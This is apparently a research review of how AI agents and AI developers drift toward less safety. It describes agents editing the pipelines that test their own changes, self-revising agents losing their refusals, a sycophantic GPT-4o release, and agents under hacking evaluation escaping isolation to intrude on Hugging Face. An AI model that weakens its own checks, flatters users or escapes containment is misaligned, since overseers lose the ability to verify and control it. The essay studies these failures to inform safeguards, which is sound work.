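The agents used five frontier models from 2026: GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. All five wrote secure code less often when insecure examples were present, by an average of 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the most, from 91 percent to 42 percent, and the smallest drop was 25 points.

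The effect was much weaker when agents did not need the surrounding code. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a project that already contained unrelated applications. Compared with a project containing no other applications, insecure ones lowered the share of results that both worked and were secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Kinds of flaws that could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become generally careless.

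When researchers asked three of the agents to review flawed code that they had just written, the agents found the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, in 76.5 percent of cases they cited similar flawed code elsewhere, though a model's explanation of its own choice may not be accurate. Agents rarely volunteered a warning about the flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, in 11.8 percent of cases, and three of the five models never did.

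Instructions changed how much the agents copied. When the researchers told the agents to follow the project's conventions, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings widened to between 39 and 55 points. Warnings against copying bugs, or general reminders about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. This makes review harder, because following conventions is normally good practice and a flawed addition will fit in well with the code around it.

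Sun and colleagues tested only one step, but they suggest that each copied flaw can become a model for the next and that the cycle can amplify over time. A rough calculation from their figures shows how far this might go. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol writes secure code 91 percent of the time when all similar code is secure and 42 percent of the time when none is, with a straight line in between. If a share *s* of the similar code is secure, the next piece will be secure with probability 0.42 + 0.49*s*. The share stops changing when

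*s* = 0.42 + 0.49*s*, which gives *s* ≈ 0.82.

The secure share of the examples would settle at 82 percent, whether they started out fully secure or fully insecure. Copying would thus raise the share of insecure code from the 9 percent that the agent writes in secure surroundings to 18 percent, but it would not make the whole code base insecure.

The straight line is a guess. The decline would go further if one bad example among many has an outsized effect, and it would stop sooner if people keep repairing old flaws. The researchers picked tasks where a serious error had already happened and similar code existed to copy, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary programming. Nobody can tell from a single step whether real projects decline this way.

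### Agents that change the pipeline that tests them

Many software projects have an automatic pipeline that builds and tests each proposed version. The pipeline's settings are usually stored in the same repository as the program's code, so an agent can change both in one pull request.

Suppose an agent adds a feature that makes one test run for six minutes, when the pipeline allows five. The agent raises the limit to ten. A reviewer might well agree, since the feature is useful and one extra minute does no harm. But the agent has also loosened the check on every later change, much as the retailer's agent did when it raised the alarm threshold. Another feature that adds three minutes will now pass without anyone noticing.

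*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examines how often people review pull requests in which AI agents change both an application and the files that test, package or deploy it. The study covers 26,999 merged pull requests from popular GitHub projects, all created in June or July 2025. About 4.5 percent of the agents' requests combined both kinds of change, and more than 70 percent of these changed the build-and-test pipeline itself. The researchers matched each combined request with a similar one that changed only the application, and counted how many were merged without a review or comment from anyone but the author.

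| Author and dataset | Matched pairs | No outside review or comment, application only | No outside review or comment, combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In the larger dataset, changing the infrastructure made an outside review slightly more likely. In the smaller one, it seemed to make review less likely, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Either way, about half of the agents' combined requests went through with no visible outside scrutiny, typically within about half an hour. About a fifth of people's requests went through without such scrutiny.

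Project owners may have been merging work they had asked their own agents to do, but that can't explain the whole difference. Soualhi and Suleiman looked at contributors who weren't allowed to merge anything themselves. Outsiders reviewed 82.7 percent of these contributors' requests when a person had written them, but only 63.6 percent when an agent had.

The researchers call this problem *circular verification*. If a change alters the test that approves it, passing that test is not independent evidence that the change is sound. The researchers inferred this danger from the missing reviews. They did not examine whether the edits weakened any tests or whether the merged changes caused any damage. Many pipeline edits are harmless or add new checks.

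The figures exclude requests that maintainers rejected, and the larger dataset lacks nearly all requests from Claude Code because GitHub's interface did not supply their file lists. The data also predate the sharp growth in agents' requests in 2026, so review rates may have risen or fallen since.

### Agents that revise their own memory, tools or weights

Some agents change themselves as they work. They store lessons from earlier tasks, write tools for later use, rewrite their own instructions or train their underlying model further. They usually make these updates to improve performance, often without a person's approval.

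*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that agents making successive changes can become less safe gradually or suddenly. In the gradual case, small models from the Qwen2.5 family invented programming problems and trained themselves on the solutions for 200 steps. Every ten steps, the researchers measured how often the models responded safely to a standard set of harmful requests. This rate fell as training went on, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. This is unusually direct evidence that small changes can add up, because the researchers repeated the same test as the models changed.

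In the sudden case, which closely resembles the retailer example, a simulated customer-service agent stored a record of its actions and the ratings customers gave it. Researchers ran the agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. It behaved about as safely as at the start until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. That one experience seems to have caused most of the decline, but the timing is uncertain because each test used only ten queries and only one run was reported.

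Most of the study's other results compare an agent before and after a series of updates. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B at first refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. It then did three rounds of ordinary programming work and distilled strategies from them. When the researchers gave it those strategies, it refused only 54.4 percent. When they also told it to treat the strategies as references, not rules, it refused 66.9 percent.

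In another experiment, an automatic process spent 20 rounds improving the way a coding system organised its work. The share of harmful requests that the system refused fell from 36.3 percent to 5.6 percent. In the final design, the system produced three answers independently and then chose the best. A reviewer thinking about ordinary programming tasks would have had good reason to approve it. But the selection step tended to pick the most complete answer, and the most complete answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful.

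Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse with 25 pairs of similar tasks. The agent could write a tool during the first task and reuse it in the second, where a careless tool might cause harm. On average, agents acted unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. Because each pair had only two tasks, the results show that a flaw can persist but don't show whether flaws build up.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, criticise this work for comparing agents before and after they revised themselves without showing that the revisions, rather than chance or some other factor, caused the failures. The coding agent's fall in refusals from 99.4 to 54.4 percent is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. But the stored strategies also made its prompt longer, and adding unrelated text might have reduced refusals too. The criticism is stronger for the customer-service agent, because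 the explanation there depends on the logs of one run.

Das and colleagues tried to fix the problem by running two copies of each agent. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, one copy first did five ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory or tools as it worked. The researchers then switched revision off and gave that copy five safety tests. The other copy took the same tests but could never revise itself.

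One paper reports that self-revising agents behaved unsafely in 43.9 percent of 720 tests and unrevised agents in none. This contrast greatly overstates the usual difference because an automatic search had repeatedly rewritten the tasks to find ones where the self-revising agent failed and the unrevised agent did not. The zero is largely a result of that selection. This kind of search is useful for finding possible failures, but not for estimating how often they happen.

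The results for every task tried during the search are more informative. Self-revising agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and unrevised agents failed in 833, or 24 percent. Even this 8-point gap may be too large, because the search was still aimed at finding tasks that the self-revising agents would fail. Only the self-revising agent failed on 514 tasks, and only the unrevised agent failed on 242, so revision may have prevented some failures.

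Some of the revisions were easy to defend when the agent made them. For example, one new tool removed private details from documents only on request, where removal had been the default. This is convenient for a user who wants the full document, but it could expose private details when the same tool is later used to prepare a document for a stranger. In the selected tests, the self-revising agents also completed more tasks (47.2 percent against 35.7 percent), so someone who tracked only task completion would have seen an improvement.

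SEABench also has gaps. A single AI model, Kimi K2.5, judged whether each action was safe and whether a revision had caused a failure, even when Kimi was the agent. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute a failure to a particular revision, because the twins differed in all the revisions at once. They also tested safety only after the five ordinary tasks. A single bad revision could therefore have produced the same result as a steady build-up.

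Researchers sometimes use "drift" for a change within a single task. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, describe an agent that refused to delete a patient's record, then repeatedly read the database and finally tried to delete the record anyway. The agent failed to keep to its stated intention, but its tools and settings did not change and the next conversation would have started from the same state, so this was not cumulative drift in a deployment. The study used only four tasks of at most ten turns, with older models such as GPT-4o.

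### Which results show accumulation

The experiments differ in how many successive changes they followed, and in whether anything stood between a proposed change and its adoption.

| Study | Successive changes | When researchers measured safety or quality | What could block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | 10 rewrites | After each | Nothing |
| Orlanski and colleagues | 3 to 8 instalments | After each | Nothing |
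| Agyekum and Santos | Up to 5 repairs | After each | Nothing, but a scanner reported failures |
| Roy | More than 285 rounds | Throughout | Tests and AI reviewers |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | 200 steps | Every 10 steps | No safety test |
| Shao and colleagues, customer service | 100 rounds | Every 10 rounds | No safety test |
| Das and colleagues | Revisions during 5 tasks | Afterwards only | No safety test |
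| Sun and colleagues | 1 | After the change | Nothing |
| Soualhi and Suleiman | 1 | Not measured | Project maintainers |

Three results show losses building up over many steps: the vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's rewrites, the erosion in SlopCodeBench and the declining safety of the self-trained models. Only the first and third concern security or safety, and both come from models that are now old. The customer-service agent also changed over many rounds, but it failed abruptly. Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence on current frontier models, but they measured one step and inferred the effect of later ones.

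Nothing blocked a bad change in the three series with steady losses. In the two that improved, agents received regular feedback from tests, and in Roy's system the tests could also stop a change. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that testing made the difference, but they suggest that volume alone does not make agents' work decay.

None of these experiments reproduces the situation at the retailer, where a competent reviewer approved every change and the deployment still became unsafe. Tayebati and colleagues' experiment, in which an agent accumulated tested rules, came closest, but the slow decline was in the agent's task performance, not its safety. A direct experiment would have agents propose several hundred changes to a realistic deployment and experienced engineers accept or reject each one. Every few weeks, the researchers would run the same safety tests on the current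 system and a frozen copy of the original.

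## Recorded cases at AI developers and the dispute over what they show

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence from real deployments is what AI developers have published about their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have each described approved changes that made a product worse, and OpenAI has described the decisions that preceded a break-in by agents it was testing. People made most of these changes and decisions, so the cases are much more relevant to whether AI developers drift as NASA did before Challenger than to what happens once agents propose most of the changes.

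### GPT-4o: flattery from a combination of changes

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For each major update, OpenAI's staff often test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it before launch. One stage of training is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on the weight of each signal.

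The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of a user and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably increased sycophancy further, since users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

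A combination of changes can matter even when no single change does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 2 points less than a candid one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.8 points in favour of flattery. With any one change, the flattering answer is still 1.2 points behind, so training discourages it. With all three, it is 0.4 points ahead, and training begins to encourage it.

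OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Results generally looked good in the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and in the A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version.

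The only warning came from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch. They said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. The numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users in the trial had liked the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

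The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied on users' approval, as did the new reward signal. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on both.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems, including deception, block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

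OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. The company had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. The changes also reached users in a single release, so the case resembles the combination of features in the Boeing 737 MAX more than a slow build-up over months. Comparing the release with a much older version of GPT-4o would have caught the problem only if someone had measured sycophancy.

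### Claude Code: three changes in six weeks

In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Took effect | Change | Reason | What went wrong | Undone or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Long pauses for thought made the program look frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent | April 7 |
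| March 26 | Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | Resumed sessions would be faster and cheaper | A bug deleted it again at every later turn, making the agent forgetful and repetitive | April 10 |
| April 16 | Length limits added to the system prompt | A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy | Coding quality fell | April 20 |

On March 4, Anthropic chose to make medium effort the default because, in its tests, this gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks. The company announced the change inside the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old setting after more users complained, and now says it made the wrong tradeoff.

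The change on March 26 contained a plain mistake, but it passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

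Anthropic later gave the faulty change to two of its models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. A reviewer who could not see those repositories could reasonably have approved the change.

The length limits capped the model at 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers deleted lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method known as *ablation*, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the limits. Anthropic says the limits, combined with other changes to the prompt, had hurt coding quality.

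Unlike ordinary review, ablation retests a line no matter how long ago someone approved it. But Anthropic changed the method and the set of tests at the same time, so its account does not establish which change exposed the drop. Removing one line at a time can also miss combinations. If two lines do the same damage, removing either one leaves the damage in place, and a 100-line prompt has 4,950 pairs to check.

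Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Many staff were using a version of the program meant for testing new features instead of the public one. The company has since promised to have more staff use the public version and to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt.

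The losses from the first two changes overlapped for only 12 days, and Anthropic had dealt with both changes before it made the third. The changes also affected the quality of the agent's work, not its safety, which helped Anthropic find them. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific examples. Those users would have had nothing to report if the changes had only reduced a safety margin, as happened at the retailer.

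Anthropic presents all three changes as decisions by its staff. It does not specify whether a person or Claude wrote the faulty code.

### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full hacking ability.

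According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen early signs of the problem in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to one of the cybersecurity evaluations. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The chronology in OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for this advice. The activity may have seemed less alarming because some suspicious activity would be expected during a test of hacking skills.

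An internal service failed on July 4, and an alert the next day led responders to a serious security breach. They took the service offline and revoked the credentials that agents had obtained. They closed the weaknesses they knew about on July 5 and 6, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The fixes were incomplete, and agents had bypassed the controls again by July 8. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems followed between July 11 and 13.

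The leaders who handled the July breach did not understand the significance of what the team had seen in May and the responders had seen in June. OpenAI also did not know about the intrusion at Hugging Face until about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. It did not connect the breach with its own agents until July 20.

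Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but only the period from July 7 to July 13. The public record of the decisions in May, June and early July therefore depends on OpenAI's own account.

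These decisions differ from the retailer's because nobody loosened a setting. OpenAI let the evaluations continue, and later restarted them, while evidence accumulated that the existing controls were too weak. That resembles the cycle Vaughan described at NASA, in which a warning led to a review and then to another flight. But NASA's cycle lasted more than four years and OpenAI's about six weeks. There is also no record of anyone at OpenAI arguing that the earlier signs were acceptable because no harm had followed.

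### Four mechanisms and two explanations

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to drift because four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters are already present in them. *Production pressure* comes from competition between a few leading developers, and between the United States and China. *False assurance from prior success* arises when a company takes a good test score or an uneventful release as proof that its standards are high enough. *Structural secrecy* is Vaughan's term for how dividing an organisation into teams and ranks keeps safety information from people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Erosion of independent oversight* happens when regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate. AI companies largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, and much of the expertise needed to check their work exists only inside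 them.

The three cases support this argument unevenly. Structural secrecy fits the Hugging Face incident well, since a team had seen signs in May that the leaders in July did not know how to interpret. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as an example of false assurance, but the published decisions support that reading less clearly. Structural secrecy does not fit GPT-4o, because the testers' doubts reached the people who decided on the launch. The problem there was closer to the reversed burden of proof on the night before Challenger's launch, since vague doubts had to outweigh good numbers. The Claude Code changes fit none of the four well, apart from ordinary pressure to make a product faster and cheaper.

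The paper also cites a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found these mechanisms in all of them. This makes it more plausible that AI companies have them too. But, as with Rasmussen's model, mechanisms this widespread can't be used to predict which organisations will have a disaster.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his security blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger argues that companies trust model output too much. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, he writes, and attackers can mislead them through *prompt injection*, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Companies should therefore run security checks on a model's output before acting on it. Instead, they let unchecked output trigger serious actions. Since this usually goes well, they relax further or drop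 human review, and "temporary" shortcuts become standard practice.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the developer Simon Willison endorses the argument and wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

The retailer's decision in June shows how a good record can mislead, as Rehberger fears. Staff had approved nearly all refund requests up to $200, so their review seemed unnecessary. But customers had sent those requests knowing that a person would read them. Once the model could pay up to $200 without review, fraudsters would have more reason to try to trick it, and the old approval rate would no longer be a good guide to whether review was needed.

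Rehberger's evidence does not fully support the argument. One of the essay's main observations is that vendors sell agents while warning customers that the same agents might compromise their computers. An open warning is different from NASA's gradual redefinition of acceptable damage, and a customer may decide that the benefit is worth the risk. Trust should also grow if models become more reliable. A researcher would need to know whether a company measured errors and successful attacks before it removed a check to tell justified trust from normalization. The essay does not provide this information for any company.

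Barkett and colleagues similarly concede that their own evidence fits both normalization and organisations learning under difficult conditions. Safety researchers have left AI companies in protest, companies have revised their safety policies, and models that do well on tests have behaved badly in use. AI developers also talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures stay the same.

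### Do safety policies follow evidence or competitors?

To distinguish the two explanations, Barkett and colleagues propose studying how companies revise their safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and it should refine or strengthen the capability thresholds that trigger more safeguards. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, the wording should grow more permissive, and clauses that let the company adjust to its rivals should become more entrenched. They leave this test for future research.

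Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, set out which dangerous abilities each company tests for and which safeguards it will require. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions to its policy. The table applies the test to seven dated steps at the two companies.

| Date | Company | Step | Stated reason or occasion | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
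| October 2024 | Anthropic | Interval between rounds of tests extended from three months to six | The last round had finished three days late | Unclear |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Changes among leading developers | Competition |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | More kinds of insider excluded from a security standard | Standard first took effect that month | Unclear |
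| February 2026 | Anthropic | Commitment to pause dropped, regular risk reports added | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, rivals without equal safeguards | Mostly competition |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Oversight trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given in the log | Stricter, cause unclear |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Separate framework published on legal compliance | New rules in California and the European Union | Law |
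| August 2026 | OpenAI | Rewrite of the Preparedness Framework under way | Hugging Face intrusion and a new model's hacking ability | Safety evidence |

The October 2024 revision can support either explanation. Anthropic missed its own testing deadline by three days and then doubled the time allowed between tests, which looks like changing a rule to fit a failure to follow it. But the company published the lapse itself, and argued that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short interval encouraged rushed ones. Whatever the motive, a longer interval lets a model change more between tests.

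Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. The standard had previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. The company may have lowered a requirement it could not meet in time, or its engineers may have learned from trying to meet the standard what it could realistically cover.

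The clearest early reference to rivals is in a new clause in OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for using the clause. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken steps to reduce the danger.

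The same revision was stricter in other ways. OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work and began studying further dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, found the new version much better on the risk that a model misbehaves while OpenAI is using it internally. It criticized the sections on safeguards for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and said the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

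Anthropic's policy on responding to competitors comes closest to what Barkett and colleagues predict, because it moved in one direction over three versions, until what had been an emergency exception in 2023 was the normal arrangement. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, in 2024, allowed it if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and would now adopt stronger safeguards itself only if other companies did or if it had a clear lead.

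Anthropic (2026) said it made the February revision partly because governments had acted slowly and it could not meet some of the higher requirements without help from others. It also said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but that the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies, it said, took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

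Discovering that a test is unreliable counts as learning, but it does not by itself justify a weaker promise. Uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason for more caution. Anthropic had taken the cautious course and put the safeguards in place when it could not tell whether a model needed them.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive on closer study because Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and now had to publish reports covering all its public models and some internal ones. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. They prefer an honest statement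 of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

Only one of the seven steps clearly follows evidence about safety, but the sample is too small and informal to settle the dispute. Anthropic's policy alone had gone through nine versions by July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The test also has no category for revisions prompted by law, such as the framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May. The stated reasons come from the companies, which would rather be seen as learning than as giving way to rivals.

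Timing alone would not solve this, because competitors act often. If rivals make important releases at random, once a month on average, 63 percent of all dates fall within 30 days after at least one release. With two a month, the figure is 86 percent. Most revisions would therefore come soon after a competitor's release even if companies paid no attention to their rivals. A more careful study would fix the list of events in advance and ask readers to judge whether each revision was stricter or looser without knowing its date.

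### When OpenAI held a model back

How a company acts when its rules are hard to follow is better evidence of its commitment to them than how it words them. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security standards, as its Preparedness Framework required. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating, the first for any of the company's models.

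The response to the Hugging Face incident also took time and money. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

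The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Changes made after a breach are also weak evidence against normalization. The theory concerns how organisations treat warnings before a serious failure, and a public intrusion would make almost any company more careful for a time. The slowing of Astra is stronger evidence because it followed a test result and a rule written in advance, though it came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion. A single model that may have crossed a written threshold is also easier to hold back than a long series of small changes that each pass.

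## How slow erosion could lead to severe harm

When GPT-4o began to flatter users and Claude Code began to forget what it was doing, users complained and the developers undid the changes. Drift would have to differ from these cases in three ways to cause a catastrophe, meaning large-scale harm that nobody can reverse. First, the changes would have to weaken safeguards, not just the quality of the product. Second, the system would need the power to do something irreversible before people could stop it. Third, several safeguards would have to weaken before anyone reviewed them together, since otherwise the ones still working would probably catch the failure.

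The retailer's agent loosened several safeguards and nobody reviewed the combined effect, but the worst possible outcome was a loss of $400,000. Suppose instead that a deployment sets the disinfectant dose at a city's waterworks. An agent raises the threshold for alarms after a run of false ones, lengthens the delay before automatic shut-off and increases the maximum dose, each time for a good reason. Here, the same kinds of change could let people drink poisoned water.

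Safeguards partly determine whether a mistake can be reversed. Operators can flush out a wrong dose if they notice within minutes, but not once it has reached people's taps. A longer delay before the shut-off can therefore make a recoverable mistake irreversible, even though the system has gained no new powers.

### Five safeguards that each get a little worse

Suppose the waterworks has five safeguards: a limit on the dose, a program that checks each command, a sensor in the pipe, a human operator and the automatic shut-off. Each misses 5 percent of dangerous commands. If the misses are independent, the chance that a dangerous command gets past all five is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 in 10 million.

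Now suppose that small changes raise each miss rate to 15 percent. The chance that all five safeguards miss becomes 0.15<sup>5</sup>, or about 76 in a million. Each safeguard misses three times as often, so the whole system fails 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times as often.

None of the five teams would see so large a change, since each safeguard still stops 85 percent of dangerous commands. If each team assumed that the other four safeguards had not changed, it would expect the share of dangerous commands that get past all five to rise only from about 3 to 9 in 10 million. The last team to weaken its safeguard would underestimate that share by a factor of 81.

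Five independent safeguards can weaken a lot and still protect a single site well. If the waterworks produced ten dangerous commands a year, one would get past all five about every 320,000 years before the drift and about every 1,300 years after it. But a thousand sites that had all drifted this far would together have a failure about every 16 months.

One cause can disable several redundant parts, so nuclear engineers do not simply multiply failure rates in this way. Analysts at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, group components that are likely to fail together, usually because they share something like a manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. When they find a deficiency in one component, they also raise the estimated chance that similar ones will fail with it. The NRC says this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's total risk.

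A common shortcut is to assume that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables all the components. The table applies this assumption to the waterworks and adds a case in which the drift creates the shared cause.

| How the misses are related | Gets past all five, before drift | Gets past all five, after drift | Average time between failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
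| Independent | 3 in 10 million | 76 in a million | 320,000 years, 1,300 years |
| All five share a tenth of their misses | 0.5% | 1.5% | 20 years, 7 years |
| Independent at first, then all five miss the same extra 10% | 3 in 10 million | 10% | 320,000 years, 1 year |

The 243-fold increase in risk applies only if the safeguards are independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses are cases that all the others also miss, the risk starts out 16,000 times higher than it would be with independent safeguards, and the drift then only triples it.

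In the last row, the changes make the safeguards fail together instead of independently. Suppose storms make the river muddy, which sets off false alarms throughout the waterworks. An agent that maintains all five safeguards might relax each of them during storms. Every change would fix a real nuisance, but if a tenth of dangerous commands came during storms, that tenth would get past all five safeguards. Five agents that were copies of one model might make the same changes without communicating, since they would probably reason alike about the same problem.

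### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The same concern applies to layers of protection against harmful AI behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that several safety techniques would protect no better than one if they all failed under the same conditions.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared mistakes by asking GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones) and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safety, accuracy fell to 71 percent and the correlation was 0.60. By comparison, the shared tenth in the table corresponds to a correlation of only about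 0.1.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a second opinion. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

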